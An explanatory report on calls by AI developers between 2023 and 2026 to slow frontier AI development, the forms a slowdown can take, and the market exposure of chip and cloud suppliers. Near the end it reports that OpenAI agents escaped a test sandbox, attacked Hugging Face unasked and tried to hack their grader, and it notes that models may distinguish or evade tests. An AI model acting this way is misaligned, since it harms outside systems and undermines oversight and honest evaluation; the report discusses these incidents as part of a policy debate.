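# Calls by leading AI developers to slow AI development, and how markets reacted to them

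## What does it mean to slow AI development, and which shares would it touch?

In an AI slowdown, companies deliberately reduce how fast they make AI systems more capable. Since 2023, some of the people who build the most capable systems have asked for one. The heads of several leading companies did so within one weekend in September 2026, and AI shares fell around the world on the next trading day. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind.

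A call for a slowdown, a commitment to one and an actual slowdown are three different things. An executive who makes a call argues that AI development should go more slowly. A company that makes a commitment promises a specific act, such as postponing a model. Development has slowed only when a company trains, uses or releases models later than it otherwise would have.

News reports often use "pause" for any slowing of AI development. Strictly, a pause stops a defined activity for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

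### How developers make and use a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each error the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

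Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into a product. Developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. For a programming task, the score may record only whether the code passes its tests.

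The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards. Staff often use the model inside the company well before customers can. Fist and Khan estimate in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that this private period lasts weeks to months. After release, the finished model runs for its users, a stage called inference. Inference also needs chips, and it needs more of them when a model reasons at length before it answers.

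Gains in capability come from several of these stages, so a rule aimed at one can miss the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power when a model is used, although larger pretraining runs still help. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record on perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts the next token. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded from this record that pretraining had barely advanced between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The evidence is limited because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of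 the curve is an artefact. But if Mowshowitz is right, a limit on pretraining alone would not have affected most of OpenAI's gains in those years.

The 2026 calls center on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A developer's newest model writes research code and proposes experiments, which helps produce a better model sooner, and that model does more of the work in the next round. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, relays two doubts about that finding: Anthropic withheld much of the underlying data from the public report, and its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its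 capabilities. Faster improvement also does not have to become self-sustaining. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen, and Fist and Khan allow that shortages of computing power or diminishing returns could hold growth to its current rate. The loop runs inside the company, on models it may not yet have sold to anyone, so a slowdown rule that covers only public release would not stop it.

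### The forms a slowdown can take

| Form | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium above a line | Training runs above a set amount of computing power, or work on models above a set capability | Smaller runs; inference on existing models |
| Cap on the growth of computing power | Production or installation of new AI chips beyond the cap | All use of existing chips, including training |
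| Checkpoint | Progress past a threshold, until the developer shows evidence of safety | Work below the threshold |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later models, for a fixed time | Other uses of the new model; research with older ones |
| Delay of one training run | Pretraining of one particular model | Smaller experiments; later training and sale of existing models |
| Hold on release | Public access to a finished model | Use inside the company; training of its successor |

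The most drastic proposals limit the computing power used in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "pause button" that would prevent training runs beyond a critical number of floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training. Computing power is convenient to limit because large runs need large, visible stocks of chips, but it is only a proxy for capability. If researchers find more efficient methods, a model trained just under the limit next year may outperform one trained just over it today. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore restricts research that would weaken the limit and tracks newly made chips to monitored data centres, but permits inference on existing systems.

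A limit based on capability itself would avoid the proxy, but someone would have to know what a model can do before its training ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so it favours conservative limits. It also favours a long halt, saying that five years might not be enough.

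Chips keep accumulating during a moratorium on training unless someone limits them as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that when computing power grows during a pause that everyone obeys, a country that later cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap in capability has not changed. A secret training run that takes 100 days on today's chips would take 50 with twice as many. A cap on hardware would prevent this speedup, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes the extreme case, a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips.

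A checkpoint causes no delay if the developer already has the required evidence, but it can last indefinitely if the evidence never comes. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version in November 2026 in which developers would agree not to cross common limits until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The outcome depends on who judges the evidence and how good the tests are. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative.

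The remaining forms are milder, and Anthropic had adopted all of them by the end of November 2026. It set a waiting period of 14 days, postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News reported that smaller experiments continued during the postponement, so researchers could still refine the methods that the delayed run would use. The waiting period exempts safety and security research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. It also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date of the postponed run. A hold on release is easier for outsiders to observe, but it does not address recursive self-improvement, and Fist and Khan worry that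 a widening gap between the models companies use and those the public can use would concentrate power in the companies.

### Acting alone, on condition, or together

Any of these forms can be unilateral, conditional or coordinated. A company that acts unilaterally slows down regardless of what its rivals do, and bears the cost alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

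A conditional commitment takes effect only if something else happens first, usually rivals slowing down too. It protects the company from being the only one to stop, but it may never bind anyone. Conditions can also loosen a commitment. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

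In a coordinated slowdown, several developers follow a common rule, which may be an agreement among companies or a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that the main difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals of November 2026 is that OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers and Anthropic on legislation. Governments could also make the rule by treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an agreement between the NATO states and China, and discusses a design in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any signatory can halt development by withholding its key.

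Whether one developer stops or all of them do matters to investors as much as to safety researchers. If one developer stops alone, its customers can move to a rival, which needs chips to serve them, so total demand for hardware may hardly change. Under a rule that binds every developer, no rival could pick up that demand.

### From developers' spending to listed shares

Developers need far more money than their customers pay them. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). In 2026 it raised $122 billion from investors to help pay for AI infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). Much of that money becomes revenue for listed companies.

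A slowdown would reach the cloud companies first. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Oracle own or lease data centres and rent out the computing power inside them. They buy AI processors, mostly from Nvidia and some from AMD, or have their own made with Broadcom's help. SK Hynix and Micron supply the fast memory used with each processor. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced processors, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which also sells to the memory makers. Other firms provide the power equipment, cooling and networking. Some of the construction is financed with debt. *AI Roundup 147* (2025) reported that OpenAI's data-centre partners were about to owe nearly $100 billion, and that banks might lend another $38 billion to Oracle and the data-centre builder Vantage.

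Most of the spending that supports these share prices has not happened yet. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, with partners that include Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reported that the company spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter pace, it would need about 45 years to spend $900 billion. This rough comparison shows how much growth the suppliers are counting on, and why their shares could fall on talk of a slowdown even if it would not cancel any current orders. ASML is especially exposed to changes in expectations because chipmakers buy its machines for factories that will serve demand years ahead.

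Other listed companies own part of a developer. Microsoft and the Japanese group SoftBank both have large stakes in OpenAI. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) put SoftBank's investment at about $65 billion by October 2026. SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day in June on a report that OpenAI might postpone its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. Because the timing of an IPO has no direct bearing on the pace of AI research, a drop in SoftBank's shares is weak evidence of how investors view a slowdown if IPO news arrives at the same time.

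AI developers' suppliers often own shares in them too. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its IPO, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A slowdown could reduce both Nvidia's orders and the value of its Anthropic shares. Even a slowdown that stopped no training could hurt suppliers if it made investors less willing to fund developers that run at a loss.

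How much a slowdown would reduce orders depends on its form. A moratorium on chip production would directly hurt Nvidia, the memory makers and ASML. A ban on large training runs would remove one source of demand, but inference could still use many of the same chips. A hold on releasing a model would mainly hurt its developer and the companies that resell its models, and a six-week delay might only move some spending from one quarter to the next. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times for *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* that a pause would slow the training of the next models while current ones continued to serve customers. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth. His view is plausible for a short pause by a few companies, but much less so for a long moratorium that governments enforce.

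Investors could not trade OpenAI's shares during these events because the company was unlisted, with a listing expected in 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, after Amodei published his September essay and only eleven days before he published the sequel. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price depends heavily on advertising. Most of the market evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from suppliers and part-owners whose shares also move with interest rates, earnings and the wider market. Analysts have to estimate how much of a day's fall those influences explain before they attribute the rest to a call for a slowdown.

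## Who called for a slowdown between 2023 and July 2026, and on what terms?

OpenAI raised the possibility of a slowdown before anyone campaigned for one. Its February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, set out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The essay said that "at some point" the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit growth in the computing power used to create new models, and that developers would probably have to coordinate to "slow down at critical junctures". One reason was that society might need time to adapt even if developers could control such systems. OpenAI set no date or threshold and did not offer to slow down first. It planned to keep releasing more powerful systems in the meantime because it thought people would cope better with gradual change than with a sudden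 jump.

### The pause letter of March 2023 and the replies to it

A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter quoted OpenAI's "at some point" passage and replied, "We agree. That point is now." It called on all AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If developers could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

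The developers and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that general AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. The letter justified the pause by warning of a flood of propaganda, the automation of satisfying jobs and the loss of control over civilization. It also described a race to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control.

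The request would have been hard to apply as written. The letter didn't say how to measure a system's power. The FAQs referred to models "larger than GPT-4", but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not have checked which models the pause covered. The pause also had a minimum length but no test for ending it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper that proposes pauses triggered by test results, points out that the early calls for a moratorium were not linked to evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

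The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, co-signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Elon Musk also signed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it, announced a competing developer, xAI, in July 2023. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, and some researchers at DeepMind signed too, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not.

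Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter in April at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If so, OpenAI, the letter's main target, was not training a successor to GPT-4 that a pause could have interrupted.

In May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They proposed two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year". They also proposed an international authority, similar to the one for nuclear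 energy, that would inspect the most capable systems and could restrict their deployment. Companies could keep building models below a high threshold without licences or audits.

Developers in 2026 would call an annual limit of this kind pacing. It applied to capability rather than to computing power, as in OpenAI's February essay, but the three founders did not suggest how to measure capability. They rejected a complete stop because they thought it would take something like "a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then, as building superintelligence was becoming cheaper each year and more organisations were attempting it.

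Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. Journalists often mention this statement together with the pause letter, but its signatories didn't ask for a slowdown, so company heads could sign it and keep training models without contradicting themselves.

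### Promises to pause under stated conditions

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that set out when it would stop development. The policy consisted of what Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments: if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have certain protections in place. These had to guard against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because those levels would apply to models several generations away.

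GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had to pause development and deployment only if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. A dangerous ability alone did not trigger a pause, so Anthropic could avoid one by preparing early enough. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. The pause would have lasted until the protections were ready. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including programs that detect and block content related to chemical and biological weapons, and later judged that this level had proved feasible.

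*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, in which 93% agreed that AGI developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The wording did not define what counts as sufficient, which later became a serious difficulty. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the RSP's publication. OpenAI pledged to pause development at its highest risk tier, "critical", until it could build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

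### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading developers said they would prefer more time. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society and would require coordination. Amodei argued, however, that rivals abroad were building the same technology and that an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. A few weeks later, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* summarized their position as being that no single company could slow down without action by regulators.

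Semafor's report was about version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and, separately, stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

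The two lists can differ greatly, as they do at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic places this threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the industry list, a developer at this point should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by the most powerful states nor malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's own list contains ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and published risk reports with outside review. A developer that could not make the argument required by the industry list would presumably have to hold back. But Anthropic had replaced its earlier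 commitment to pause with a conditional one, promising to stay in line with the industry list only when it could be confident that the other relevant developers were doing so too.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had produced fewer clear answers than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and politicians had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to provide some of the protections at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently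 not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Some of these reasons support the change better than others. Anthropic acknowledged that unclear tests make it hard to persuade other companies to stop, but they do not prevent a company from being cautious on its own, as Anthropic had been when it applied protections to models without knowing whether they had crossed a threshold. The argument about competitors bears most directly on a pause. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had made the same point to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

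The original promise was also weaker than many people had assumed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the revision written from inside Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and version 3.0 made competitors' behaviour part of the main rule. Anthropic had issued three further revisions by the end of May.

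### Requests from outside the companies

Campaigners asked for more over the same period. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the ban had stated conditions for ending and no minimum length. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, and the total later passed 134,000.

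In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the proposal with five others. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group did not think people could prevent superintelligence altogether. The group wanted to slow the research, require more transparency from developers and spread power across more companies and countries.

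### The companies ask for an option to slow down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and safety research could catch up with the technology.

Their reason was recursive self-improvement. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also had each new model try to speed up the same small AI training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

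The evidence was less clear for research judgment, the part of the work that people still do best. Favaro and Clark described 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time, but the judge was another copy of Claude. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. All this evidence came from inside the company, and some outsiders were not convinced, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

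Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if two conditions held, but it did not promise to do so. Someone would first have to build systems that let developers check on one another worldwide, and the other developers at or near the frontier would have to slow down in a way that Anthropic could verify. Favaro and Clark wrote that this would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead. The participants would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mainly change which company was in front.

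Four days later OpenAI took a similar position. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organization should coordinate the leading AI efforts, partly to make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say when that would be. In the same essay they named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, though that is the technology most likely to make a slowdown necessary. They expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, and thought that safety research would need such systems to make enough progress.

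### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

On 28 July, while the industry was still discussing the attack, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to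 "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text they signed does not call for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to wanted the ability to slow down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause.

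The US government could already hold back individual products. According to Nolan, in the two months before the statement the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. But it had no way to check what every developer in every country was training, and the statement was about tools for that broader kind of oversight.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list saved by the programmer akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 533 of them worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. More people signed later, and the blogger Simon Willison gave a total of 1,324.

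An unusual number of senior people signed the letter. Besides Amodei, they included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* does not list Altman or Hassabis among the key signatories. However, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said a day after the letter's publication that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

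Most employees did not sign on the first day. Mowshowitz relays an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn, and not signing is weak evidence of opposition because the statement had been public for only a few hours. Nearly half of the signatures came from the developer that had campaigned hardest for an option to slow down, so the total makes support look more evenly spread across the industry than it was.

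Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic linked the statement to its June essay. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI had also used the words "at some point" in February 2023.

The signatories held very different views about what should happen next. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban might become urgent, while another OpenAI employee, who signs as Vie McCoy, opposed stopping. The breadth of support is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies expect AI research to speed up and want to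 be prepared, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular slowdown.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to be fatal, criticized this vagueness. He argued that the public could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while the signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was necessary, because many of the signatories would not have signed a stronger statement.

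### What changed in three years

By 2026, leading AI developers were among those calling for a slowdown. In 2023, the heads of the three leading developers had declined to sign the pause letter, and Musk was the best-known businessman who signed it. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz considered the absence of Musk's xAI conspicuous.

By 2026 the request had become smaller. The 2023 signatories wanted a stop within days, at a named level of capability and for a stated minimum time, while the employees who signed in 2026 wanted governments to develop the tools for a slowdown that might never happen. Both groups thought that all the major developers had to take part. The 2023 letter called on developers to stop first and on governments to step in if they failed, whereas the 2026 statement put the tools first because its signatories doubted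 that any company would stop without them. OpenAI's position had changed least, because its founders had already proposed an annual limit on capability and an international inspectorate in May 2023.

The main reason for a slowdown had also narrowed, from many harms from ever larger models to the automation of AI research. A halt to large training runs would have addressed much of the concern in the 2023 letter, but it would do less about the danger described in 2026, because a company can keep using a model it has already trained to do research internally.

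As more developers called for a slowdown, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause alone. In 2023 it promised to pause unilaterally if its protections were not ready, though it kept the right to change the policy. By June 2026 it expected to pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same, and nobody had yet built the systems needed to verify this.

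## What did the calls of September and November 2026 propose?

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, six weeks after signing the employees' statement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The statement had asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible later, but Amodei now wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." On 30 November he published a second part with proposals for legislation, and OpenAI proposed a rather different plan within hours.

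### Why Amodei changed his position

The first reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at helping to build their successors. He feared that unchecked recursive self-improvement would outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His second reason was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars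 in damage. Less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, so he wanted every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

The argument combines recorded misbehaviour with a forecast of a botnet. Anthropic's formal assessment of its own models was much less alarming. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in August the company rated the risk of its models going off the rails as "low", up from "very low". The rating and the forecast can both be right, because the rating covered one company's existing models and the forecast covered the whole industry's models up to a year later. But anyone who doubts that capabilities will grow that quickly has less reason to accept the urgency.

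Some Anthropic researchers wanted the company to be more careful. Jacob Coxon resigned the same week the essay came out, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Joe Benton had left the safety team two weeks earlier, saying that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

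Amodei still thought that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. At the time, he had asked what anyone would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, meaning whether an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models did misbehave in ways that researchers could study, and he called them an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. He therefore thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers spent the time on safety.

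According to NDTV Profit, he wanted developers to use the time for four things. They would fix operational weaknesses, for example in monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). They would do more alignment research, so that models remain safe as they grow more capable. They would work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which might explain unexpected behaviour. They would also improve their tests, since powerful models may be able to evade the existing ones.

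The operational work needs no new science. A company can repair a leaky sandbox in weeks if it assigns enough people. Alignment and interpretability are research problems, and nobody knows whether a year or two would be enough to solve them.

### The three steps

Amodei's plan had three steps, which he said did not have to happen in strict order. In the first, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators from outside organizations such as METR. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. The evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.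 NDTV Profit adds that they could publish their findings independently, subject to some confidentiality and security limits.

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but the blogger Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside evaluators would not slow development by themselves. They would help mainly by making a developer's promise to slow down believable to its rivals, since they could see if the developer broke it.

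In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wanted governments to help arrange the talks and perhaps grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. NDTV Profit describes four levels of possible agreement. Countries could first ban especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons with AI, and then require safety assessments before a model's release. The third level would limit how far AI may improve itself, and the fourth would slow development more broadly. Amodei thought the first two levels were more achievable than a global slowdown. This is a problem for his plan because only the harder levels directly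 address his main worry, AI that speeds up its own development.

He also wanted to preserve the American lead over China. The United States would tighten export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and act against chip smuggling and unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. It would also better protect model weights from theft. These measures are meant to let American developers slow down without being overtaken, but they also give China a reason to suspect that an agreement would preserve its disadvantage.

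### How a capability checkpoint would work

Amodei preferred to limit the pace through checkpoints, at which a developer must show evidence of specific safety properties before it develops a model further or deploys it.

Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer tests its model at intervals during training and stops training when the model first succeeds. The developer then has to show that the model stays inside its sandbox even when it has a chance to leave, and that the company's monitoring catches agents that staff have set up to misbehave. Embedded evaluators repeat the tests and look for behaviour that the developer missed. If the monitoring misses too many of the agents, the developer has to improve it before training resumes. If the evidence holds up, training continues to the next threshold, where the requirements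 are stricter.

Amodei also considered limits on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI, but he thought developers could evade these more easily than assessments of behaviour. A checkpoint delays careful developers only briefly but careless ones for much longer, so it gives both a reason to do the safety work early.

The weak point of Amodei's checkpoints is that they would depend at first on tests he considers inadequate, since better testing is one of the four things he wants more time for.

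### What the other company heads agreed to

Altman replied the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He also accepted the first step, promising to give independent evaluators employee-like access. His post did not mention limits on the rate of progress, antitrust exemptions or an agreement with China, but he wrote that OpenAI would have more to share soon.

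Musk replied only "Dario is right" and did not offer evaluators access to his own company. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan, and that Musk backed the argument without naming any policy.

Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through". He supported the essay's general direction but did not commit Google DeepMind to anything specific.

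| | Slower pace in principle | Embedded evaluators | Limits on the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Committed Anthropic | Proposed, through coordination |
| Altman | Yes | Committed OpenAI | Not mentioned in his reply |
| Musk | Yes, in general terms | No commitment | Not mentioned in his reply |
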